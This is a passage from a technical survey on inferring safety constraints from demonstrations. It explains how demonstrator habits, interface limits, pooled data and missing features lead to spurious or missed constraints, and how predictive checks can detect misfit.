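| Follow the nominal reward | 30% | 2.8% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| Follow it ten times as strictly | 5.1% | 59% | 0.6% | almost 0 | 1.6 |
| Dislike the aisle | 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 3.3 |
| Never use the aisle | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Grows without limit |

A hard-constraint method eventually stops mistaking a dislike for a constraint, but a soft-constraint method keeps matching how often the demonstrators use the aisle. In the formula, a penalty of 3.3 on the aisle is equivalent to a dislike worth 3.3 units of reward. The designer chooses to call it a constraint, and the demonstrations neither support nor contradict that choice.

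The demonstrators in the second row of the table have no quirks, but they follow the reward more closely than the learner assumes, with β = 10 instead of 1. They therefore take the carpet in 90% of deliveries, and the aisle has a 35% chance of going unused for 20 deliveries, compared with 0.08% if β were 1. A demonstrator's lack of skill can also cause an innocent candidate to be selected. Someone who finds the aisle hard to steer through will avoid it, and a robot that steers better will learn to treat the aisle as forbidden.

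In real data, it is hard to tell whether an innocent candidate was selected by chance or because people habitually avoid it. In Scobee and Sastry's study of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle, the algorithm selected three cells that the obstacle did not occupy. If each volunteer walked once, a permitted cell at the threshold of 0.1 could go unvisited by chance with probability up to 20%, so a few such cells on a whole floor are unsurprising. But people may also leave some clearance around an obstacle, and the nominal reward could not have captured that habit because it came from walks across an empty floor. More volunteers would remove the errors due to chance, but a cell that people avoid out of caution would stay selected unless someone stepped on it.

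### Options the demonstrator never had

Demonstrators may also avoid a route because their equipment prevents them from taking it. A joystick that moves a robot arm along one axis at a time rules out smooth diagonal movements, even if the arm can make them. If the learner's nominal model includes these movements, their absence looks like the effect of a rule. The calculation is the same as for demonstrators who never use the aisle, but here the share is exactly zero for every demonstrator. More data from the same joystick therefore cannot eliminate the candidate.

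The general framework treats such a limit like any other constraint, such as the weak engine in Scobee and Sastry's car example. Learning that limit is useful if the agent will drive the same car, but the constraint would be spurious for an agent with a stronger engine.

Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, studied demonstrators limited in this way. They measured robots' task performance rather than inferring constraints, but their results show how a learner can inherit an interface's limits. In one grid world, experts who could move only up, down, left and right travelled along the top row and down the right-hand column. The agent could also move diagonally, which gave it a much shorter route, but it stayed on the experts' path under every standard imitation method they tested.

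One of these methods shows part of the reason. It learns a score for how close each state is to the goal, but it trains the score towards zero on the states the agent itself explores, so the agent has little incentive to leave the demonstrated path. When the agent's own run passes between two states with reliable scores, Li and colleagues' method instead fills in the scores of the states between them. With this change, the agent found the diagonal. On a real robot arm, with demonstrations from a one-axis joystick, their method picked up an object in 12 seconds, while directly copying the expert's actions took 100.

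Li and colleagues assume that an expert who avoided a shortcut would have taken it if the interface had allowed this, whereas a constraint learner assumes that a rule prevented the expert from taking it. In the delivery building, their method would probably send the robot across the wet floor. Neither assumption is safe unless the designer knows what the interface allowed the expert to do.

If the designer knows which actions were unavailable to the experts, they can remove those actions from the nominal model during inference and restore them when the agent acts. In the grid world, this would prevent a spurious ban on diagonal moves. The interior tiles would still be wrongly banned, because many four-direction routes across an open grid are equally short and the experts always took the same one out of habit.

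Demonstrators can also lack an option because they never noticed it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. Freedman et al. simulated such errors in reward learning by giving the person one set of possible demonstrations and the robot an incorrect version of that set, with 24 trials for each type of mismatch.

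The median loss was zero for every type, since the robot's beliefs often changed too little to alter its behaviour. The worst losses came when the person's set and the robot's imagined set each contained options the other lacked, and the best option was only in the robot's. These losses could be ten times the largest in the neighbouring categories. In the extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice for the worst one available and learns the opposite of what the person wants.

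In a more natural example, a person considered only routes that ended at a goal, all of which crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. As a result, it earned 0.666 less than it would have with the right set of options, in an environment where the goal was worth 2.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors cancel out on average if the robot is as likely to imagine too few options as too many, and the person would choose the same thing either way. Interfaces and inattention do not meet that condition, because they only remove options. A constraint learner treats the absence of an imagined option from the person's choices as evidence of a constraint, so these errors all lead it to forbid too much. The effect is larger for options that would have been more attractive. Forbidding an unavailable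 route with nominal mass 0.02 gains only 0.02 nats, well under the threshold, while forbidding one with mass 0.5 gains 0.69.

### Several demonstrators treated as one

For hard constraints with a fixed reward, pooling demonstrations from different people usually prevents spurious constraints. One person's violation is enough to eliminate a candidate, so a candidate that forbids a route survives only if everyone avoids that route, and people with varied tastes take more routes between them.

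A learner risks selecting an innocent candidate when it fits a single reward to everybody. Suppose three routes lead to a goal. The left one crosses four grass tiles, the right one crosses four rock tiles, and the middle one crosses two of each. Half the walkers gain 1 for each grass tile and lose 1 for each rock tile, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Each group takes its favourite route 98% of the time and the middle one 1.8% of the time. On average, the pooled walkers cross as much grass as rock, so the best-fitting single reward gives both tiles the same value, and the learner predicts that each route gets a third of the traffic.

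The model with one reward for everyone therefore predicts that about a third of walks will take the middle route, but few do. Forbidding the route gains 0.41 nats, and there is a 70% chance that none of 20 walks use it, so the algorithm will probably select it as a constraint. A learner that modelled the two groups separately would predict 1.8% for the middle route, and forbidding it would gain only 0.02 nats. With one reward for everyone, more data eventually removes the error, since the chance that the route goes unused falls to 3% after 200 walks. More walks are needed when the walkers' tastes are stronger, and a soft method would keep a penalty of 3.3 on the route however much data it had.

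Shah and colleagues built their method to separate such groups. It alternates between estimating which group each trajectory came from and updating each group's reward and the shared constraints. To test whether separating the groups helps, they ran the method with one group and with two on the same mixed demonstrations, and repeated the comparison with 50 random datasets and a threshold of 0.05.

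| Measure | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of permitted tiles wrongly forbidden | 2.19% | 2.06% |
| Share of selected constraints that were true | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Share of true constraints found | 93.5% | 95.5% |

Treating two kinds of expert as one made almost no difference. About one in seven selected constraints was spurious either way, although the false-positive rate in the top row looks tiny because it is calculated over all the permitted tiles. Scobee and Sastry divide by the number of selected constraints instead, so the two papers' rates are not comparable. The small effect doesn't refute the example of the three routes, which depends on a compromise path that looks attractive on average but appeals to nobody. The grid in this experiment may not have had such a path.

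In the same experiment, on a 5-by-5 grid, the method's constraints had a mean squared error of 0.027, against 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for one based on a neural network. The version with a single group scored 0.0267, so separating the groups cannot account for most of the advantage. Most of it probably comes from fitting the reward to the demonstrations, whereas the maximum-likelihood method takes the reward as given. If so, the result suggests that a learner has less need to infer a rule from behaviour missing from the demonstrations when it can attribute the absence to a preference. It can do that only if its reward has a feature for that preference.

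### Companions of the missing rule

The causes described so far can mislead a learner even if its candidate set is complete. If the true constraint is missing, there is another cause, because a candidate in the set may happen to cover much of the same behaviour.

Suppose 40% of nominal routes pass a warning sign, and the candidate list includes "do not pass the sign". Routes that also cross the wet floor make up 38 of those 40 percentage points, and routes that stay on dry ground make up the other 2. Demonstrators who obey the true rule pass the sign in 4% of deliveries (0.02 divided by the permitted mass of 0.50). The candidate gains 0.51 nats, five times the threshold, and there is a 13% chance that none of 50 demonstrations violates it. A wholly innocent candidate of the same mass, with no routes that cross the wet floor, would be ruled out almost at once, since demonstrators would violate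 it in 80% of deliveries.

A companion lasts longer because most of its mass comes from the hazard, and only the small innocent part can produce a violation. The limit of e^(−tN) therefore doesn't apply to it. With more data, a hard method will eventually drop the sign, but a soft method would keep a penalty of log 16, or 2.8. Every route to the loading bay crosses the wet floor. If every route past the sign did too, no demonstration in this building could count against the candidate.

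Adding the true rule to the list solves the problem here, although it did not for the habit. Once the algorithm has selected "never cross the wet floor", the sign accounts for only 4% of the remaining predicted traffic and selecting it would gain 0.04 nats, so the algorithm leaves it out.

Even if nobody can name the true rule, demonstrations from other places or tasks can separate it from its companions. They could come from a building where the sign stands on dry floor, or from a task that gives people a reason to walk past the sign. Kim and colleagues' multi-task method relies on the same idea. Varied tasks also help with habits if some of them make the avoided option attractive enough to overcome the habit. They don't help with an interface that stays the same throughout.

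### How much a slightly wrong model can matter

Habits, skill and interfaces all make the learner's model of the demonstrator wrong. No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in what the agent learns. Theorists have studied this question for reward learning, where the reward is unknown and there are no constraints to select.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked which wrong models still lead to the right optimal policies, given unlimited data. A model that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any misspecification. The Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, is much more robust, and gives the right optimal policies as long as the real demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A wrong β does no harm in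 either the Boltzmann or the causal maximum-entropy model, because the learner compensates by rescaling the reward.

A constraint learner with a fixed reward has no such freedom, so a wrong β changes its nominal masses. The second row of the aisle table shows the consequence. Neither model in Skalse and Abate's analysis is robust to a wrong discount rate (how much less the demonstrator values later rewards) or wrong transition probabilities.

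That analysis treats two rewards as either equivalent or not, so it does not measure how large the errors are. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that under any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, two rewards can be almost 1 apart and still produce almost identical behaviour. For example, someone who cares very slightly about reaching a place and someone who cares very slightly about avoiding it both wander nearly at random. They also prove that if the learner's discount rate or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the error cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

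These are worst cases, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic about typical ones. They also prove that any dataset of continuous actions could plausibly have come from a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, yet leads the learner to a badly wrong reward. But their construction alters the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which no natural bias would do.

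Their positive theorem assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with curvature of at least c. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the KL divergence between the real demonstrator and the model. If c = 0.2 and the divergence is 0.01 nats, the squared error is at most 0.1, so the typical error is at most about 0.3. For a single soft penalty, the log-likelihood of a run has curvature r(1 − r), where r is the predicted violation rate. The learner's model therefore satisfies this assumption while r stays well away from 0 and 1, but not as the penalty approaches a ban and r approaches 0.

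Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the learner's model of the demonstrator affect the inferred reward. They used three grid worlds, with simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted or underestimated how often moves go wrong, and a spacecraft-landing game. They also collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. They trained a policy to imitate these people and gradually shifted the learner's model from a near-perfect pilot towards that policy. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the model improved, and small errors in the model never produced a very inaccurate reward.

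Skalse and Abate object that distance between parameters is a poor measure, since two rewards with close parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. They also object that Hong and colleagues leave the concavity assumption largely unexamined. A more important limitation for constraint learning is that each experiment had a single unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the learner could represent its true value. A constraint learner chooses from a list of candidates that may not include the true constraint, and it can select any of them to account for a mismatch between its model and the data.

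The warning sign shows how a missing rule can amplify a small misfit. Suppose the demonstrators also have a habit of never taking the dry routes past the sign, which would otherwise make up 4% of their deliveries. This moves their behaviour only 0.04 nats from the model under the true rule. If the true rule is in the candidate set, the habit has no effect, because adding "do not pass the sign" would gain less than the threshold. If the true rule is missing, "do not pass the sign" gains 0.51 nats and is selected, and no delivery will contradict it. In this building the mistake rules out only a few routes that nobody used. A robot that carried the constraint to another building would avoid such signs there too, even where the floor was dry.

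## How real hazards stay open

A missed hazard is behaviour that the true constraint forbids but that remains available and attractive after selection. The selected constraint C leaves open every trajectory that is in F(C\*) but not in F(C). A maximum-entropy agent that obeys C will break the true rule at the rate

violation rate = (nominal mass of the trajectories left open) / (1 − m(C)).

If forbidden behavior has a nominal probability close to zero, missing the constraint hardly matters for the task at hand, as with the ban on moving up and to the left that Scobee and Sastry's algorithm never found. The omission can become dangerous when the task changes. Suppose a forbidden route has a nominal probability of 1%, and a new task adds 4 units of reward to it. Its odds rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and the agent takes it in 36% of runs.

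### Why the gap attracts the agent

A constraint is visible in demonstrations because people gave up reward to obey it. An agent that optimises the same reward without the constraint can still get that reward, so it is drawn to the places the demonstrators avoided. Zhang and colleagues' theorem on shortcuts implies that an agent that gets more reward than an optimal demonstrator is violating the true constraint, even if it obeys every constraint it has learned.

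Kim and colleagues give a condition for recovering a constraint exactly. For every expert, some policy that the constraint forbids must earn more reward than the expert's own policy. There must also be as many distinct experts as state-action pairs, which would be 648 on a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves.

Zhang and colleagues also showed this attraction in an experiment with four simulated mazes containing hidden obstacles. A planner looked for the shortest path to the goal through cells that a learned constraint marked as safe. The table compares the true constraint with those learned by their own method (CF-KKT) and an earlier one (ICSDICE). Each entry gives the average return, followed by the share of time steps spent in violation.

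| Maze | True constraint | CF-KKT | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | −58.2, 1.8% | −55.6, 4.2% | −45.8, 17.4% |
| Wide | −70.2, 3.2% | −68.5, 8.5% | −63.4, 20.0% |
| Disk | −48.5, 0% | −48.3, 8.0% | −47.1, 14.0% |
| Zigzag | −68.3, 6.0% | −62.4, 9.3% | −56.4, 20.9% |

Even with the true constraint, the planner sometimes clipped a corner because its controller did not follow the path exactly. In every maze, the constraint that allowed more violations also produced a higher return, though some of the differences in return are small. The networks could have represented these obstacles, so the gaps came from errors in learning, not from a missing candidate. The pattern was weaker on harder tasks. With a simulated four-legged robot, CF-KKT had both the higher return (2,449 against 2,265) and fewer violations (15 steps in 1,000 against 82), so return alone cannot be used to rank methods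 by safety.

### Closing part of the hazard

With no constraint, the delivery robot crosses the wet floor on 50% of its runs. Maximum likelihood eventually selects "no loading bay" as the stand-in constraint, and the robot then crosses on 0.20/0.70, or 28.6%, of its runs. The stand-in reduces total crossings but increases use of the wet-floor route it leaves open from 20% to 28.6%.

With the perimeter route set to zero, the robot also averages a reward of 0.16 per delivery, compared with 0.12 for the demonstrators it learned from.

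While a hazard is open, learning a spurious constraint that forbids harmless behaviour can make the agent less safe. If the robot also learns "no narrow aisle", it crosses the wet floor on 0.20/0.55, or 36.4%, of its runs. A new hard constraint lowers the violation rate only if the hazard makes up a larger share of the behaviour the constraint removes than of the agent's current behaviour.

These percentages assume that the robot is as noisy as the demonstrators, with β = 1. A robot that always takes its best remaining route crosses the wet floor either every time or never. The carpet and the second wet-floor route have the same nominal reward, so a small change in either reward decides whether the robot crosses. The table shows how often robots with different values of β cross the floor. In its last three columns, the robot has learned "no loading bay", and where the two routes' rewards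 differ, the worse route's reward has been reduced by 0.1 units.

| Robot | No constraint | Wet-floor route better by 0.1 | Equal | Carpet better by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 50% | 29.4% | 28.6% | 26.6% |
| β = 10 | 98.1% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 24.8% |
| Always takes the best route | 100% | 100% | Depends on how it breaks ties | 0% |

A difference of 0.1 barely affects the noisy robot but determines what the strict one does. When the wet-floor route is slightly better, learning "no loading bay" doesn't make the strict robot any safer, because it crosses the floor by another route. When the carpet is slightly better, it stays off the wet floor until someone moves a cart onto the carpet.

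### Measuring the mismatch exactly

Patel and Damiano prove an identity in 2026 that gives the 28.6% directly. Let μ be the distribution over trajectories before anyone imposes a constraint, χ the set of trajectories that the specified constraints permit, and χ\* the set that the true constraints permit. Imposing χ instead of χ\* changes the distribution by a total variation distance of exactly

1 − μ(χ ∩ χ\*) / max{μ(χ), μ(χ\*)}.

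In words, the distance is one minus the shared mass divided by the larger of the two masses.

This follows because each constrained distribution is μ restricted to its permitted set and divided by the mass of that set. The two distributions overlap only on trajectories in both permitted sets, where the smaller probability is the one divided by the larger mass. The total variation distance is one minus the sum of these smaller probabilities.

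For the delivery robot, μ is the nominal model. "No loading bay" permits a mass of 0.70. The true rule permits 0.50, and "no loading bay" permits all of that too, so the distance is 1 − 0.50/0.70, or 0.286. This overlap is also why the distance equals the violation rate here.

When both kinds of error occur, algebra shows that the distance equals the larger of the violation rate and the share of the demonstrators' permitted behaviour that the learned constraints rule out.

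| Selected constraints | Violation rate | Permitted behaviour ruled out | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| No loading bay | 28.6% | 0 | 0.286 |
| No loading bay and no narrow aisle | 36.4% | 30% | 0.364 |
| No central zone | 0 | 40% | 0.40 |

The distance is therefore an upper limit on the violation rate, but it doesn't identify the kind of error. By this measure "no central zone" is worse than "no loading bay", even though "no central zone" is the only option in the table that keeps the robot off the wet floor.

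The identity also requires both distributions to come from the same μ. It does not apply to a robot that always takes its best route. The distance between that robot and one that takes its best route under the true rule is either 0 or 1. The masses also change if the layout or the rewards change.

### Missing rules in sequence decoding

Patel and Damiano study sequence decoding, not agents. Their models label each step of a sequence, for example with a person's activity, and rules about the order of labels help exclude impossible answers. In one experiment, they generated sequences of 200 steps in which activities A, B and C occurred in that order, with rests in between and a long final state. Each step produced its label's typical symbol about 69% of the time. They changed only the rules they gave the fitted model, using 150 test sequences.

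| Rules supplied | Labels correct | Sequences obeying the supplied rules | Sequences obeying the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Order rules omitted | 98.0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| A and B swapped | 92.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Contradictory | No output | No output | 0% |

Leaving out the order rules did little harm, while a wrong order made every answer invalid. Even with no rules, 87.3% of the decoded sequences obeyed the true rules. Adding the rules in stages raised this to 90.7%, then 94.7% and finally 100%. The share of correct labels rose only from 97.9% to 98.1%, partly because the final state fills roughly 144 of the 200 steps and is easy to label.

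Omitted constraints can still be harmful for agents despite this result. The observations came from sequences that obeyed the rules, so they gave evidence of the right order even when the decoder lacked the relevant rule. An agent choosing its next action has no such evidence, and its reward favours the behaviour that the missing rule would have prevented.

Omitting constraints also sometimes caused problems in decoding. On fruit-fly gene transcripts, a neural network with no rules labelled 90.7% of positions correctly, but none of its sequences satisfied all the rules. Enforcing the rules exactly made every sequence valid but raised accuracy only to 91.7%.

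When extracting rules from training data, Patel and Damiano would rather miss a rule than add a false one, because a missed rule only leaves more sequences possible. For an agent, those extra sequences include the ones with the highest reward.

### Permitting only mixtures of what people did

A learner can start from what people did and permit only that, instead of choosing what to forbid. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose such a method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. The demonstrations must be safe but don't have to be optimal, and the learner doesn't have to know the demonstrators' rewards.

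The designer supplies a list of features, such as speed and distance to other cars. For each demonstrator, the method adds up each feature over a run, counting later steps slightly less, and averages the totals over runs. This gives one point per demonstrator in a space with one dimension per feature. The safe set contains every policy whose averages lie in the convex hull of these points, meaning they are a weighted mixture of the points. Standard constrained reinforcement learning then finds the best policy in the set for the agent's new task.

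The safety proof assumes that each true constraint caps the expected total of some cost, and that the cost is a weighted sum of the features. If every demonstrator stays under the cap, any mixture of their feature averages does too. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions, because for any policy outside the hull, some constraint consistent with all the demonstrations would make it unsafe.

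Tests of the method used a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. The simulated demonstrators had different routes and driving preferences but the same constraints. In one test, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the agent had to drive straight. In another, the agent learned among defensive drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones.

In all the tests, every policy the optimiser found inside the safe set obeyed the true constraints. But with few demonstrations, it sometimes found no policy in the safe set, and in those cases the car stopped before the intersection and received no reward. Reaching high returns took about 200 demonstrations.

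Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with methods that learn rewards, including one that was given each demonstrator's reward and learned only a shared penalty. These methods achieved decent returns but were often unsafe. They mostly avoided crashes, since crashes also lowered the reward, but they broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars when this raised the reward. They broke constraints substantially more often on a new task, probably because a penalty large enough for the old rewards was the wrong size for the new one.

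Some of this failure is unavoidable. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each may account for at most half of the presses. The only safe policy presses them equally often. That policy is optimal only if both buttons have the same reward, but then pressing one button every time is just as good. A single shared penalty also cannot work for two tasks if one rewards both buttons equally and the other rewards one button more.

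Kim and colleagues object that an agent limited to mixtures of earlier behaviour cannot generalise and may do very badly on a new task. In the test of driving straight on, the agent completed a task that nobody had demonstrated, which partly answers the objection. It could do this because CoCoRL compares policies only by their feature averages, so a new policy counts as safe if its averages match those of a mixture of old ones.

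### Hazards that no feature measures

That flexibility can also leave a hazard open. Suppose the delivery robot's features record only whether a delivery uses the loading bay, the central zone or the narrow aisle. One demonstrator always takes the carpet, another the aisle and a third the perimeter. A robot that crosses the wet floor on every delivery, without using the bay or the aisle, has the same features as the carpet demonstrator because both routes go through the central zone. CoCoRL therefore puts this robot in the safe set. If the wet-floor route has a slightly higher reward than the carpet, the robot will take it every time.

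The safety proof fails here in the same way that Kim and colleagues' guarantee fails when the true constraint is outside the class. If the features miss a part of the true cost that lies between −η and η at each step, a policy in the safe set can have a true cost up to 2η/(1 − γ) higher than that of the mixture of demonstrators it matches, where γ is the discount factor. More demonstrators would not reduce this bound.

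The same problem arises when a feature measures the right quantity in the wrong form, such as average speed instead of speed at each moment. For example, if all the demonstrators drive at a steady 50 km/h because that is the limit, the safe set also permits a car to spend half its time at 40 and half at 60, since the average is the same. To rule this out, the designer has to add a feature that records when the speed is above 50.

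The designer doesn't need to know that a feature is dangerous, however. If the delivery robot's features included wet floors, every demonstrator would score zero on that feature, and so would every mixture of them. The safe set would therefore exclude any route that crosses one. Adding features can only shrink the safe set, so a long list makes the robot more cautious. At the extreme, the designer could record how often each state-action pair occurs. This would cover every cost that depends on states and actions, but it would also limit the robot to mixtures of the demonstrators' own patterns of visits, which Kim and colleagues object to.

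The driving experiments don't test what happens when a feature is missing. The features cover position, speed and heading, with indicators for crashing and leaving the road, and the true constraints are weighted sums of these features. Lindner and colleagues say that one of the method's main limitations is that it needs a suitable feature representation.

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) studies the same gap in reward learning. Its learner matches a teacher's demonstrations in the features it can observe but lacks others that the teacher cares about. The paper defines teaching risk, which measures how bad a policy can be for the teacher while looking optimal to the learner. If the risk is small, matching the observed features guarantees a nearly optimal policy. If it is large, the paper proposes teaching the learner new features, starting with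 the one that reduces the risk most. This requires a teacher who knows the true reward, so a designer who doesn't know the true constraint is in a harder position.

### Options missing from the model

The learner's model can also have the wrong list of options the demonstrator could have chosen. In reward-learning simulations by Freedman and colleagues, the harm varied widely depending on which options were missing. A robot had to learn how a person valued avoiding lava and finishing quickly, in four grid worlds where the goal was worth 2. Its hypotheses always included the true reward, so only the list of options was wrong. The table gives the average regret, which is the reward lost compared with a robot that had the right list.

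| Error in the robot's list | Best option known to | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits some of the person's options | Both | 0.04 | Not reported |
| Adds options the person lacked | Both | −0.04 | Not reported |
| Omits some and adds others | Both | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| Adds options the person lacked | Robot only | 0.23 | 1.64 |
| Omits some and adds others | Robot only | 2.06 | 24.7 |

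A negative figure means the wrong list helped. Since the median was zero in every row, the high average in the last row comes from a few very bad trials, and the worst of the 24 accounts for half of it. Omissions had little effect while the person could still choose the best option, though they tended to make the robot overconfident.

A constraint learner discovers a rule by noticing that people declined something attractive, so it cannot discover a rule about an option missing from its model. Suppose the designer doesn't realise that a robot can cross the wet floor without going to the loading bay, and so leaves that route out of the nominal model. The model then assigns probabilities of 37.5% to the bay, 25% to the carpet, and 18.75% each to the aisle and the perimeter. After the algorithm selects "no loading bay", the model predicts 40% for the carpet and 30% for each of the other two,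 which matches the demonstrators' behaviour exactly. The residual is zero, and more data from this building will not change that. But once the real robot finds the missing route, it will take that route for 28.6% of its deliveries.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large list of options, since adding options that the person lacked did little harm as long as the person still had the best one. A larger list makes a constraint learner less likely to miss a hazard. However, the learner may also forbid things that the demonstrators could not do, as with the joystick that could not move diagonally.

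## How to detect that no candidate fits

After learning "no loading bay", the delivery robot still crosses the wet floor on two in seven runs, and nothing in the algorithm's output would make the designer suspect this. The designer can detect the problem by comparing the demonstrations with the learned model's predictions. The model predicts that people will often take the second route across the wet floor, but nobody does, and this mismatch becomes clear after about a dozen deliveries. Finding the cause is harder, because a missing constraint, a wrong reward and a careless demonstrator can all make the model fit badly.

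### Why selection gives no warning

The selection score compares candidates with each other, so one scores highest even when none matches the true constraint. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2022) uses Scobee and Sastry's selection rule but estimates each candidate's nominal mass by simulation. It trains a policy to imitate the nominal demonstrator and counts how many of the policy's trajectories enter each candidate region. The ranking is therefore complete before anyone gives a demonstration, and a demonstration can only remove regions from it.

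In the main test, a person steered a one-tenth-scale car along a track by remote control and swerved around an obstacle marked on the road. The candidates were 28 regions, 14 in each lane. Given one run at a time, the method picked the region closest to the obstacle in three of seven runs. In the other four, it picked a neighbouring region because the driver had turned slightly earlier than necessary. If the list had contained neither region, the method would have returned the next one that the car had not entered, with no sign that anything was wrong.

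Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule doesn't help either. It depends only on how much the next candidate would reduce the KL divergence, not on how much divergence remains. For the delivery robot, the algorithm stops with a residual of 0.336 nats because no remaining candidate can reduce it, and it would stop for the same reason if the residual were ten times as large.

Even a confidence set can fail to show that no candidate fits. Park and colleagues describe a standard construction called universal inference, which uses half of the data to select a model. The set then includes every model whose likelihood on the other half is at least a fixed fraction, such as 5%, of the selected model's. If the selected model is one of the candidates, it is always included, because it is compared with itself. The set is therefore never empty, however badly all the candidates predict.

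### Predictive checks

To find out whether any candidate fits, we need to compare the fitted model with the data instead of with other candidates. In 1980, the statistician George Box proposed working out what the model would have predicted before the data arrived, then checking whether the actual data would have been surprising. In 1996, Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern developed a version called the posterior predictive check, for models already fitted to data.

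For constraint learning, the check has four steps:

1. Draw a set of constraints from the posterior, or use the selected set if the method returns only one.
2. Simulate as many demonstrations as the real dataset contains.
3. Compute the same measure of misfit for the simulated and the real demonstrations.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the simulated misfit is at least as large as the real one.

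If this happens in only 1% of the simulations, either the model is wrong or the demonstrations are unusual. The check doesn't require an alternative hypothesis, so it can signal a problem even when nobody has thought of the true rule.

Stocking and colleagues already run most of the simulations this check needs. They drew 1,000 trajectories for the car and 10,000 for each goal in a simulated pendulum test. By a standard inequality they cite, 1,000 trajectories are enough to estimate the probability of entering a given region to within 5 percentage points at least 98.6% of the time. That guarantee covers only sampling error. If the trained policy is a poor copy of the maximum-entropy demonstrator, the check may detect that mismatch instead of a missing constraint.

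Testing the model on the same demonstrations used to select it makes the fit look better than it is. The algorithm chose "no loading bay" because nobody in the dataset went there, so the absence of such deliveries from that dataset is no evidence that the model is right. Spurious constraints selected by chance also lower the residual. The designer can account for this by holding back some demonstrations for testing or by repeating the whole selection on each simulated dataset. The calculations below assume that "no loading bay" came from earlier deliveries and that the designer tests it on new ones.

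### Testing the remaining likelihood

The learned model gives the second wet-floor route and the carpet a probability of 28.6% each, and the narrow aisle and the perimeter 21.4% each. If people behaved this way, the average log-likelihood per delivery would be −1.376. The demonstrators actually use the carpet 40% of the time and the other two safe routes 30% each, which gives an average of −1.425.

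The shortfall is only 0.05 nats. The log-likelihood of a single delivery has a standard deviation of 0.142 under the model, so the average over N deliveries has a standard deviation of 0.142/√N. The shortfall reaches two standard deviations at about 33 deliveries. With that many, the test would detect the problem only about half the time, because the observed average varies too. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 67 deliveries.

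This shortfall is much smaller than the residual of 0.336 nats because the demonstrators also behave more predictably than they would under the model. They spread their deliveries over three routes instead of four, which raises the average likelihood and hides most of the misfit. If the forbidden route were unattractive, the demonstrations could even have a higher likelihood than expected. For example, if the hidden rule forbade the perimeter and allowed the wet floor, the average would be 0.045 nats above its expected value, and a test that flags only low likelihoods would miss the misfit.

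Stocking and colleagues suspect an unknown constraint when a trajectory earns much less reward than should be possible. For hard constraints, this is equivalent to checking for a low log-likelihood, because the log-likelihood of a permitted trajectory is its reward minus a constant. Before the robot has learned any constraints, the shortfall in reward is 0.208 per delivery and can be detected after about 7 deliveries. Selecting "no loading bay" in place of the missing constraint reduces the shortfall to 0.05, which makes the missing constraint harder to detect.

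With soft penalties, the test can fail no matter how many deliveries are observed. When each of the three candidates has its own penalty, the fitted model still predicts that 20% of deliveries take the second wet-floor route, yet the demonstrators' average log-likelihood is exactly its expected value under the model. The test fails in this way whenever a maximum-entropy model matches the observed average of every feature that its reward and penalties depend on.

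### Estimating the KL divergence

A better test compares the observed share of deliveries on each route with the predicted share, using the KL divergence to measure the misfit. If the model is right, 2N times the estimated divergence, where N is the number of deliveries, roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. With four routes, the distribution has three degrees of freedom, so the test statistic exceeds 7.81 only about 5% of the time.

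The demonstrators' divergence from the model is 0.336 nats, so the statistic reaches the limit at 7.81/(2 × 0.336), or about 12 deliveries. Detection at that point is certain if nobody crosses the wet floor, because the estimated divergence is then at least −log(1 − 0.286) = 0.336, however the deliveries are split among the other three routes. The chi-squared approximation is rough with only about three expected deliveries per route. A small-sample correction raises the limit slightly and adds about one delivery.

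This works because the robot has only four possible routes. Suppose instead that it has 1,000 equally likely trajectories and the designer has 20 demonstrations. Even if the model is exactly right, there is an 83% chance that all 20 are different. If they are, each has an observed share of 1/20 and a predicted share of 1/1,000, so the estimated divergence is log 50, or 3.9 nats, although the true divergence is zero.

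Now suppose that a hidden rule forbids half of these trajectories. The true divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. There is a 68% chance that the 20 demonstrations are all different, and in that case the estimate is again 3.9 nats. By running simulations, the designer could learn that 3.9 is a normal value for a correct model and avoid a false alarm, but still could not tell the two cases apart from that value. The statistic can distinguish them only by how often trajectories repeat.

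The usual remedy is to group trajectories before testing, for example by which corridor they use. The groups need to be large enough for the demonstrations to cover them, but small enough that none mixes safe and forbidden behaviour.

### Looking for behaviour that never occurs

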